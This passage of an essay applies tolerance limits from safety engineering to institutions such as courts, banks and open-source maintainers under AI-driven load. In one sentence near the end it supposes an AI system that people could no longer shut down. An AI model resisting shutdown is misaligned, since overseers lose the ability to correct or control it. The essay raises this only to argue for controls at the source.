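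The number of settlements gives a better idea of what would be lost under a strict limit on filings. Before AI, about 390 self-represented federal cases a quarter ended in a settlement within 180 days. By mid-2025 that number had risen to more than 900, while dismissals had risen from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Judges dismissed two or three extra cases for each extra settlement. Some defendants may have settled weak claims to save legal fees, but others presumably paid people they had wronged. If the courts had held filings at their old level without regard to merit, they would have avoided most of the extra dismissals but also lost most of the extra settlements.

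## Whether institutions have stable limits

Road designers can plan around the human body's tolerance for impact because it changes little from one decade to the next. An institution's limits depend on its staff, money, rules and reputation, all of which can change within a year. Researchers who study accidents and organisations mostly agree that institutions have limits, but it is harder to determine whether those limits stay stable long enough to design around.

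### Finite capacity and drift

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) that every system has a boundary beyond which it can no longer keep up with events, because its resources are finite. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses at that boundary. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past the boundary by finding new resources or changing priorities. For example, an emergency department that receives 60 casualties from a train crash might call in staff from home and stop treating minor injuries.

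Woods proposes measuring saturation, which is how much of a system's ability to respond is already in use. This is broader than utilisation, because a ward with 90% of its beds full and ten nurses on call may have more in reserve than a ward at 85% with no nurses on call. But Woods also says that the limit of this ability is uncertain and keeps changing, and that the people in charge easily become overconfident about where it is. His theory therefore supports the existence of limits much more than their stability.

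In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explains why organisations often end up close to their limits. He describes people at work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and crossing it may have no visible effect at first because other protections still hold.

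Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the disaster to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules. The people making them were trying to save time or money and could not see how little margin the others' decisions had left. A captain's safe limit thus depends on what other people have done, since leaving port in a hurry is much less dangerous if someone always checks the doors.

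Engineers have made a similar argument about power grids drifting towards their limits. The conference paper *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. Because the model includes the pressures that Rasmussen described, it shows that his account is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift this way.

An institution's limit is sometimes simple to calculate before the institution fails. During the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors worked out that Citibank would run out of available cash if depositors withdrew 7.2% of their money, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). They feared withdrawals of 2% a day, which would have used up the cash in less than four days.

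### Variation, change, reaction and trust

Even similar institutions can have very different limits. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, found by using language models to search old newspapers. Among banks in the weakest tenth by financial health before the run, 59% failed. Banks in the strongest tenth rarely failed after a run, so no single level of withdrawals would have been safe for every bank.

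The same study also provides a good reply, because the banks' balance sheets showed in advance which ones were weak. Human bodies vary too, and crash researchers accounted for this by adding age to their formula. But Correia and colleagues had thousands of runs to analyse, and nobody has records of thousands of overwhelmed courts. Some banks also survived by temporarily stopping payments to depositors, which happened in 28% of the runs that did not end in failure. A modern regulator would probably close a bank that did this.

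A second objection is that limits move whenever staffing, law or tools change. Suppose 50 caseworkers each spend 30 hours a week on cases that take an hour and a half. They can finish 1,000 a week. If a new law adds a half-hour check to every case, the limit drops to 750. If software then halves the time per case, the same 50 caseworkers can finish 1,500.

But the method of calculation stayed the same, and managers can repeat it whenever an input changes. Grid operators adjust the ratings of power lines for temperature and wind, and air traffic managers can lower a sector's number in a storm. This works only if someone updates the figure in time. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, so a number fixed in law could be badly out of date. A law could instead require institutions to keep their own limits current, though limits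 can vary widely when firms choose them, as they have among British banks.

People may also change their behaviour once they know a limit, as traders do when they sell early to avoid a trading halt. Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and gave anti-lock brakes as an example. Banks can also do the opposite and leave a margin unused. International rules allow a bank in trouble to spend its reserve of liquid assets (cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash), even if the reserve falls below the required minimum. Credit Suisse, the large Swiss bank that nearly collapsed in March 2023, was reluctant to do this because it believed it would have to announce the shortfall, according to the Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024).

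Better rules can prevent some of these reactions. When the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) set up an emergency lending programme that month, it encouraged every bank to use it so that borrowing would not make a bank look weak. *Managing Financial Crises* (Barr, 2025) reports that more than 1,800 institutions borrowed, including many that had lost no deposits. Michael Barr was then the Fed's head of bank supervision, so he was judging his own programme, but the number of borrowers supports his assessment.

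Rasmussen proposed showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise near it. He thought this could be safer than a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed. His advice suits ferry crews and nurses, who want to avoid an accident, much better than it suits bank depositors, who each gain by withdrawing their money before the others do.

The last objection is that trust has no agreed unit of measurement. A court can decide every case on time and still lose the public's confidence. Gallup found that the share of Americans with confidence in their courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in 2024. The courts kept working, and people without lawyers brought more cases to them. Nobody can say whether a further fall of ten points would matter, or what kind of failure would follow.

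Researchers could track behaviour instead of opinions, for example by counting how many people pay a court judgment without enforcement. For banks, they could measure how much money depositors withdraw each day. But these figures show that trust is falling but not how much is left, and a bank can lose its depositors within hours. The reply to this objection is therefore weaker than the replies to the other three.

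### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for American technology companies and their investors. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and planned to raise new capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, as Barr told Congress in testimony quoted in Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*.

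According to Barr, the bank had more than $150 billion of uninsured deposits but had arranged in advance to borrow against only about $5 billion of collateral at the Fed. It took out that loan around midday, and withdrawals emptied its account within hours. Fed staff worked through the night to help it find more collateral, while online withdrawal requests for the next day passed $100 billion. California closed the bank on 10 March.

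The table compares the run with earlier and later ones. The Credit Suisse figures come from the Basel Committee, and the rest come from the St. Louis Fed.

| Bank | Share of deposits withdrawn | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 16 days | 0.6% |
| SVB, 2023 | 25%, with another 62% due the next day | 1 day | 25% |
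| Signature Bank, 2023 | 20%, with another 9% due the next day | 1 day | 20% |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | 25% | 7 days | 3.6% |

International rules are based on much slower withdrawals. The liquidity coverage ratio, written by the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. Its *Cash inflows and outflows* (2019) lists the share of each kind of deposit that a bank must expect to lose in that time. The share is usually 5% for stable, insured household deposits, at least 10% for less stable ones, and 40% for ordinary company deposits not fully insured. A 40% loss spread evenly over 30 days is about 1.3% a day, and SVB lost deposits 19 times as fast.

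American regulators did not apply this rule to SVB because it was too small, so its failure does not show that the rule failed. But suppose SVB had held liquid assets worth 40% of its deposits and could have turned them into cash at once. After Thursday's withdrawals, it would have had cash worth 15% of its deposits left. Another 62% was due on Friday, so the cash would have run out about a quarter of the way through that day's withdrawals.

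These assumed rates are estimates of the load. The limit is the amount a bank can pay out in a given time. SVB's limit had been low for some time because it had pledged so little collateral, and falling bond prices had weakened its finances over the previous year. The load then rose within a day, much faster than the limit had changed. Depositors ran because the bank was weak, whereas in a road crash the load does not depend on the limit, since a pedestrian's fragile bones do not affect the car's speed.

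Correia and colleagues found a similar difference between limits and loads in their historical data. A bank's accounts predicted failure better than they predicted runs, which also depended on news about the economy and other banks. In 53 runs that newspapers blamed on false rumours or confusion, only 11% of the banks failed, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. SVB's weakness was also visible beforehand. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary by the FSI, the Bank for International Settlements' training institute, notes that supervisors had identified problems at the failed banks but did not act quickly or forcefully enough.

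Smartphones may explain less of the run's speed than many people claimed, according to the St. Louis Fed essay, because large companies could already move money electronically in 1984. The essay estimates that technology since the 1970s has let smaller depositors withdraw their money hours or a day or two sooner. The greater difference may be that SVB's depositors knew each other, shared the same investors and exchanged warnings. A bank with 1,000 unconnected customers can expect some to stay when others leave, but connected customers may all leave at once, much as data centres with similar settings disconnect together.

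Evidence from Europe suggests that ordinary deposits have not become much less stable. *Keep calm, but watch the outliers*, by Fascione, Oosterhek and colleagues, examines monthly data from 110 large euro-area banks between 2016 and 2024. For all but one class of deposit, more than 90% of net outflows stayed below the rule's assumed rates. However, outflows at failing banks often exceeded those rates, and the period included no system-wide banking crisis. The assumptions therefore fit normal conditions and moderate stress better than the cases in which a bank most needs its reserve.

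Regulators have not decided whether to raise the assumed rates. One view in the Basel Committee report is that the rule should cover faster runs and other demands for cash. At Credit Suisse's main operating bank, extra demands from payment systems and trading partners used up almost as much money as the rule required the bank to hold for all net outflows. The opposing view is that no such rule can prevent every run, so supervisors should focus on applying the existing one. A bank that had to hold liquid assets for 87% of its deposits could lend very little, just as a road made safe by a 10 km/h limit would be too slow for most journeys.

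### Critical loads for acid rain

European governments managed to write a limit for acid rain damage to nature into law, even though the limit varied and was imperfectly known. Power stations that burned coal and oil released sulphur, which fell as acid on lakes and forests, often in other countries. In a 1985 treaty, governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions by a flat 30%. Scientists then proposed basing the cuts on what nature could tolerate. At a meeting in Sweden in 1988, they defined a critical load as the amount of pollution below which, as far as anyone knows, specified sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm.

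Researchers needed to know how much acid a lake could absorb before fish began to suffer. They measured this as acid neutralising capacity, in microequivalents per litre (a unit of electrical charge that lets chemists compare acids with the minerals that neutralise them). A 1986 Norwegian survey of about 1,000 lakes let them compare water chemistry with the state of fish stocks. A lake with a capacity of 20 had about a 95% chance of an undamaged trout population, so 20 became a common limit. Like the "safe" speed for pedestrians, this limit is a chosen point on a risk curve, and researchers derived it partly from lakes where fish had already died.

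A simple formula then gives the critical load of each lake:

critical load = yearly runoff × (original mineral concentration − 20)

The minerals, such as calcium, come from rock and soil and neutralise acid. Suppose a lake originally had 100 microequivalents of them per litre and its surroundings produce 500 litres of runoff per square metre each year. Its critical load is 500 × 80 = 40,000 microequivalents per square metre per year, or about 6.4 kilograms of sulphur per hectare per year. A lake on limestone could take far more. Nobody can directly measure what a lake contained before industrial pollution, so researchers estimate it from the lake's present chemistry.

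Researchers used a different measure for forests. They calculated how much acid a soil could neutralise as its minerals weathered before the water around tree roots contained too much aluminium relative to nutrients. The threshold for this ratio came largely from laboratory experiments on seedlings, and critics doubted that it applied to mature trees.

Scientists in each country calculated critical loads using a common manual, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the results into a European map. The map divided the continent into squares 150 kilometres wide and gave each one a load that would protect 95% of the area of its sensitive ecosystems. The remaining 5% could still suffer damage, so here too someone had to decide how much harm to accept.

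The 1994 sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo, set a long-term aim of bringing pollution below these loads, as far as possible without excessive cost. Meeting them everywhere at once would have been too expensive, so negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and the critical load. If 20 kilograms of sulphur fell on each hectare and the critical load was 5, the target was 20 − 0.6 × 15 = 11 kilograms. A computer model of emissions, winds and costs helped negotiators find the cheapest way to share out the cuts. Britain agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from 1980 levels by 2010, and Greece by 4%.

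Critical loads show that a limit can guide policy even if it varies greatly from place to place, provided that people can measure what causes the variation. Governments must still decide how quickly to meet a limit once it has been measured. The method is harder to apply to institutions, because they can change faster than a lake's chemistry, which usually changes over years or decades, and because the people in them can react to a published limit.

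### Finding a limit before a failure

A stress test calculates whether an institution would cope with an imagined load. Its value depends on the scenario and on what managers do with the result. SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of how it would handle heavy withdrawals, according to the Fed's review of the collapse, but did not fix the problem in time. The Basel Committee has raised the possibility of reporting each bank's survival period, which is how long it could keep paying depositors under stress. A bank with $30 billion available and withdrawals of $10 billion a day would have a survival period of three days. Supervisors could use this figure to judge how much time they have to act, but it could be far too high if withdrawals came faster than expected.

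Exercises can reveal practical obstacles that a calculation misses. A bank may own plenty of bonds and still be unable to borrow against them the same day. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed in the year before the run. Barr reports that American banks pledged more than $1 trillion of additional collateral in the year after March 2023, which should make emergency borrowing faster.

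Woods describes internet companies that accept small failures even at busy times because staff learn from them how the system behaves near its limits. Some companies deliberately switch off a server to see whether the others take over. A public office could similarly send one team a fifth more cases for two weeks and check its speed and errors. But a bank cannot rehearse a run with real depositors, because the rehearsal might cause a real one. Rasmussen also warned that small local experiments become less informative as systems become more connected.

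Another method is to watch how quickly an institution recovers from small shocks. If an office that can finish 1,000 cases a week receives a single batch of 200 extra cases, the time it needs to clear them depends on its normal load.

| Normal arrivals per week | Time to clear 200 extra cases |
|---|---|
| 800 | 1 week |
| 900 | 2 weeks |
| 950 | 4 weeks |
| 990 | 20 weeks |

The office keeps up with its normal work in every row, but recovery becomes much slower as it nears its limit. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and have found it in many systems that approach a tipping point. Ordinary data also show signs of it. If a fraction *r* of any disturbance remains after a week, random shocks with variance *s*² produce fluctuations with variance *s*²/(1 − *r*²). When *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and each week's figure becomes more like the previous week's.

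The best evidence for warning signs before a collapse comes from experiments. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues diluted laboratory yeast populations more and more heavily and found that fluctuations became larger and slower before the populations collapsed. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and reported in 2011 that warning signs had appeared more than a year before its food web finished changing. In both cases, the researchers knew that a tipping point was likely and took frequent measurements.

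Results outside experiments are less encouraging. In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined major stock market crashes and found that prices became more variable beforehand, but did not find the slowing that the theory predicts. Studies of past collapses can also mislead. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, selected the ones that collapsed by chance, and found that many of these showed the supposed warning signs. De Haven's study of people who survived long falls had a similar problem, because he chose his cases by their outcome.

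Even a fairly accurate warning sign would produce many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 offices are close to failing, and the sign appears in 8 of them but also in 10% of the healthy ones. It would flag 107 offices, 99 of them healthy. A manager could reasonably use it to decide which offices to inspect, but not which to close or rebuild.

Slow recovery can also go unnoticed if staff work overtime to clear each backlog, and recovery times give no warning of a single overwhelming shock. SVB, for example, did not have a series of small runs from which it recovered more and more slowly. Recovery times are therefore more useful for detecting gradual overload in courts or hospitals than for predicting a sudden loss of confidence.

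### The body and the institution compared

| | Human body in a crash | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | A 10% risk of serious injury at about 31 km/h for a 20-year-old pedestrian and 15 km/h for a 70-year-old | Among banks that suffered a run, 59% of those in the weakest tenth failed, but few of those in the strongest tenth |
| Rate of change | The impact speed with a 50% risk of death moved by less than 3 km/h in about two decades | A new law or tool can change capacity by half within months |
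| Measurability | Researchers can fit risk curves to hundreds of crashes | Fairly good for cash or cases per week, but poor for trust |
| Reaction to rules | The body does not react, though drivers may speed up slightly | People may rush to act before a limit applies, or avoid using a reserve |

Variation is the least serious of these differences, since a formula can include whatever makes one institution weaker than another. Faster change requires managers to recalculate limits every few months, which is feasible for staff hours, server capacity or cash. Reactions are harder to design around because they can change the load, as depositors' reactions did at SVB. An institution that depends on confidence therefore needs help arranged in advance, such as a lender that can provide money within hours, as well as an estimate of how much it can withstand alone.

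## Setting limits for AI risks when incident records are thin

Managers can often estimate how much extra work or disruption from AI an institution could absorb before anything fails, even when there are few useful records of AI incidents.

### The nearest published work

Hardly anyone seems to have applied the Safe System directly to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) offers seven lessons for finding and eliminating hazards in AI systems. The lessons come from system safety, an older field that studies accidents in automated systems.

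In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They concluded that societies should also reduce the harm they can expect from a given capability at a given level of use. Road engineers similarly accept that people make mistakes and try to make those mistakes survivable. Bernardi and colleagues distinguished measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting attackers, repairing software and keeping backups of patients' records.

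The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a later attempt to measure how prepared societies are, divides resilience into capacities and proposes measurable indicators for each. An indicator can show whether a country is improving, but it is not a limit. A country that doubles its cyber security staff from 5,000 to 10,000 is presumably better prepared, but the staff count does not measure how many attacks those people could handle at once.

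The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists practical measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks and teaching media literacy. It calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

### Five steps

The road method can be turned into five steps for AI:

1. Name the function to protect. "Judges decide urgent cases within a week" is specific enough to test, but "the justice system" is not.
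2. Find the load on that function that AI could raise, and choose a unit for it.
3. Estimate the load at which the function would fail, and list the conditions behind the estimate.
4. If the expected load is too close to the limit, reduce it, separate it from the function or add capacity.
5. Repeat the estimates when new models could change the load or the capacity.

For the third step, planners need measurements of the institution but not a record of past AI incidents. Software repair is a good place to try the method, because AI has already raised the load steeply and several organisations publish figures.

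### How AI raised the load on software repair

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a computer. The function to protect is timely repair, which means that developers have to fix each serious flaw and users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

AI has made flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company sees to AI.

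*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 1,400 security fixes in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, up from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. The company's total for 2026 so far is over 5,100. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the vulnerabilities.

These totals cover only confirmed flaws. The people who check reports have a heavier load because they also handle false alarms and duplicates.

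### Where the reports wait

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes figures for each stage of its search for flaws in open-source software. Claude models look for possible flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and each project's maintainers receive the reports.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
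| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages do not form a single line, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both give a much lower number of repairs, 217. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference: Anthropic knows of 629 patches but lists only 217 of them as "fixed" in its public ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repair, but it is only 12% of the flaws reported.

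Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws. Anthropic also lacked the capacity to report many flaws it had already confirmed. But adding reviewers would achieve little if maintainers could not keep up with the extra reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, its teams already consider how many reports maintainers have when deciding whom to contact. Maintainers' capacity is therefore probably the tighter limit for many projects, although some of the unpatched flaws were only recently reported.

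The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, suggests that the main bottleneck for maintainers is human judgement about whether a report describes a real vulnerability. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

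Confirmed flaws still take work. On 25 September 2026, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release and that he doubted the team could manage many more in one release cycle. Most of the fixes also had to go into older versions of the program. He gave a rough estimate of a tolerance limit before the team had failed.

### What would relieve the maintainers

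In October 2026 curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg in the 24 October issue of *Daniel's week*. Suppose a project receives ten reports every working day. Its team has 16 hours a day to assess them, and each report takes four hours. The team can assess four a day, so the backlog grows by six a day and reaches 120 after 20 working days.

| Measure | Reports a day | Hours for each | Reports assessed a day, at most | Result |
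|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 4 | Backlog grows by 6 a day |
| Senders remove half the reports as duplicates or false alarms | 5 | 4 | 4 | Backlog grows by 1 a day |
| An AI tool halves the time for each report | 10 | 2 | 8 | Backlog grows by 2 a day |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 8 | Team keeps up, at 63% utilisation |
| Team puts the less serious 90% in a separate public queue | 1 | 4 | 4 | Team keeps up with serious reports, at 25% utilisation |

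Neither halving the reports nor halving the time is enough on its own. The last measure leaves nine reports a day for whoever is willing to help.

curl has tried several ways of managing the load. In Stenberg (2026), *curl summer of bliss*, the team announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In October it limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. It then started handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity, so this greatly reduces the private queue and lets outsiders help with the rest. Attackers can also read the public reports, but the team keeps the most dangerous ones private.

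The timing of reports matters too. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic in one batch and filing them over several days to soften the impact on the team. Spreading them out lowers the peak workload but not the total.

People who send vulnerability reports could probably help maintainers most by checking the reports first and including a tested fix. They know how many reports they are about to send, and some are large companies, while many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an optional service, instead leaves the checking to maintainers. It sends reports that no human has reviewed because, the company says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity". According to VulnCheck, curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the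 scanner were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

Anthropic tries to match the service to the recipients' capacity. Its *OSS Scanner* describes the service as intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is a sensible condition, but a project that meets it now might not meet it a few months later.

Microsoft's customers face another bottleneck because they often have to test updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, reports that many organisations already struggle with this work, which takes more human effort than finding the flaws. When Microsoft fixes flaws faster, its customers therefore have more testing to do. Planners who speed up one stage also need to check whether the next can handle the extra work.

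### Testing again as models change

Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Many early AI reports of vulnerabilities described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg says these are now much less common, but better reports take longer to assess. If a team spent 30 minutes dismissing a typical false report in 2025 and now spends four hours on a plausible one, the same number of reports takes eight times as long.

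AI also affects how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. Researchers who find one normally give developers time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic no longer believes the two assumptions behind the old deadline, that people fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon.

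This is a good example of revising a limit when its boundary conditions fail. But the new deadline is based on how soon attackers might find a flaw and doesn't account for how quickly maintainers can work. A project that fixes two serious flaws a week could clear a batch of about 26 in 90 days, but would fix only about nine in 30 days. It would have to work three times as fast to clear the same batch by the shorter deadline.

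Anthropic says it will include a patch where possible and agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also allows more time for flaws that developers cannot fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. These exceptions matter because publishing a flaw on time does not protect people who cannot install a fix.

### Capability thresholds limit the source

AI companies have also set capability limits beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cyber security if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model and, at the "Critical" level, during development as well. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

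These thresholds limit the source of possible harm, while a tolerance limit applies to the load on whatever might be harmed. A model can stay below such a threshold and still cause an overload. Suppose a model can write one plausible vulnerability report an hour but cannot carry out an attack. If 1,000 people each run it for an hour, they produce 1,000 reports. At four reports a day, the imaginary project would need 250 working days to assess them. Rate limits on each account would not prevent this, because each user sends only one report.

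Conversely, a very dangerous model puts no load on the outside world while its developer keeps it secure and unused. Once the developer releases it, the load depends on how many people use it, what they do with it and how well others can defend themselves.

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends partly on society's defences, because it refers to "reasonably hardened targets". If hospitals and power companies fixed flaws in their software faster, the same model might no longer succeed against them. AI companies therefore need to know something about these defences to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

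Capability thresholds let a company act before anyone outside it is exposed. They are most useful when a single event could be catastrophic or nobody can estimate what society could withstand. Their main weakness is that each company's framework binds only that company. Bernardi and colleagues make this point about controls on AI development generally and propose societal adaptation to complement such controls, not replace them.

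### Attackers choose the weakest point

Unlike a driver who hits a pedestrian by accident, an attacker may search for the most vulnerable target, such as the least protected computer. Suppose a company has installed a fix on 990 of its 1,000 servers. A random fault in one server has a 1% chance of affecting one without the fix, but an attacker who scans all 1,000 will find one of the ten that lack it.

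An average is therefore a poor guide to safety against attack, and so is a risk curve based on past attacks, because attackers change their methods. The company can still limit how far a break-in spreads. If each server can connect to only 20 others, and the barriers between groups hold, the attacker can reach 21 servers instead of 1,000. The company can then test whether it could do its work without any one of these groups, much as grid operators simulate the loss of each line. Banks already do something similar when they set impact tolerances without considering the cause of an outage.

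Attackers may be able to combine several flaws to get past the barriers, so the company should test the barriers with simulated attacks that use current models. It also has to install fixes quickly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study new patches and work out how to exploit the flaws those patches repair. Releasing a fix can therefore increase the danger for anyone who has not yet installed it.

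The objection rules out relying on averages, but it does not rule out designing systems that can survive a successful attack.

### Some harms need only one event

A court can cope with a week of too many filings, but a society cannot tolerate even one release of an engineered virus, because it could start a pandemic. Counting such releases per month would therefore be pointless.

Planners can still estimate how many patients hospitals could treat. Suppose one person catches a new disease, cases double every four days, and hospitals can treat 10,000 patients at once. If every case needs a bed and nobody recovers in the meantime, hospitals fill up after about 53 days. Doubling the beds adds only four days, while slowing the spread so that cases double every eight days adds 53.

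| Beds | Time for cases to double | Time until hospitals are full |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 days | 53 days |
| 20,000 | 4 days | 57 days |
| 10,000 | 8 days | 106 days |

Adding beds is therefore a weak defence against a load that grows exponentially, though they would still save the patients who get them. It is better to slow the growth and, above all, to prevent the release. DNA companies can help prevent it by refusing orders for dangerous sequences, and AI companies can help by restricting models that would help someone design or produce a virus.

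The same reasoning applies to an AI system that people could no longer shut down, because nobody could safely find the limit by gradually increasing the load until control failed. For harms like these, tolerance limits can help plan the response, but prevention has to rely mainly on controls at the source.

### No unit works everywhere

Road engineers can compare a bus and a motorcycle by their kinetic energy. AI can add filings to a court, withdrawals to a bank run and vulnerability reports to a software project, but no common physical quantity exists for comparing them.

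Even within software, counting flaws can mislead. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that flaws are not all equally exploitable. Reports of flaws also take different amounts of work to assess. Dismissing a hundred reports at ten minutes each takes a maintainer about 17 hours. Assessing ten plausible reports at two eight-hour days each takes 160 hours, about ten times as long.

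Hours of skilled work are a better unit for measuring overload, and planners could also use them for courts and public offices. But hours do not measure damage. One flaw that lets a stranger take over a hospital's computers could do more damage than 1,000 minor ones. Severity ratings also differ depending on who makes them. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

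AI resilience will therefore need different limits for different functions. European scientists did much the same with acid rain, using one measure for lakes and another for forests. Without a common unit, it is hard to rank a country's weaknesses or decide how to divide money between them, but a hospital or software project can still measure its own.

### Nobody designs the whole system

A road usually has an authority that can put up a barrier, but open-source software has no equivalent. Volunteers maintain much of it, companies build products on it, researchers and AI developers search it for flaws, and users decide when to install fixes.

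Agreements with individual AI companies can do little to limit the total load of vulnerability reports on maintainers. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the vulnerabilities published in 2026, or about 0.5%. Even if Anthropic paced its reports perfectly, maintainers would still receive nearly all of the others.

One advantage of starting from what an institution can withstand is that the institution can act without everyone else's consent. The curl team did not need an agreement with thousands of researchers to close its queue for a month or change how it handled minor flaws. But the team can't make others share the burden, and turning reports away may leave users exposed. Stenberg rejects the suggestion that maintainers should ignore reports written by AI, because some of them describe real flaws.

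Other fields have assigned responsibility without a single designer. American power companies set up a common body after the 1965 blackout, and regulators hold British banks responsible for staying within their tolerances even when a supplier fails. A government could require companies that sell products containing open-source software to help pay for its maintenance, or require large-scale searchers to check their findings before sending them. The second rule would be harder to enforce against individuals using freely available models.

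### What incident records still add

Incident records can help people decide what to repair first. By mid-October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had entered the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A company that could test 100 fixes a month would need 40 months to work through 4,000, but only about a week to deal with those 26. However, a flaw enters the catalogue only after an attack, so the catalogue cannot protect the first victims.

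Records also help to show whether a larger load is causing more harm. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of recorded vulnerabilities, so when the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. By the two counts above, 1.4% would be about 670 flaws in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google's count is much lower but also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

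So far, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that AI found. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, put the share at about 1% in July, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Many of these flaws became public only recently, so the share could rise as attackers study them.

Changes in counting can also affect these records, as they did Austrian crash records. Anthropic's totals for reported and acknowledged flaws fell between October and November 2026 because it found duplicates and stopped counting them. Someone who looked only at the totals might have thought the load on maintainers had eased.

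A software project could record how long each report waits, how many hours of work it takes and whether attackers use the flaw before users have a fix. The team could use these records to update its estimate of how many reports it can handle. If attackers repeatedly exploited flaws while the reports were still in the queue, the team would know it was letting reports wait too long.
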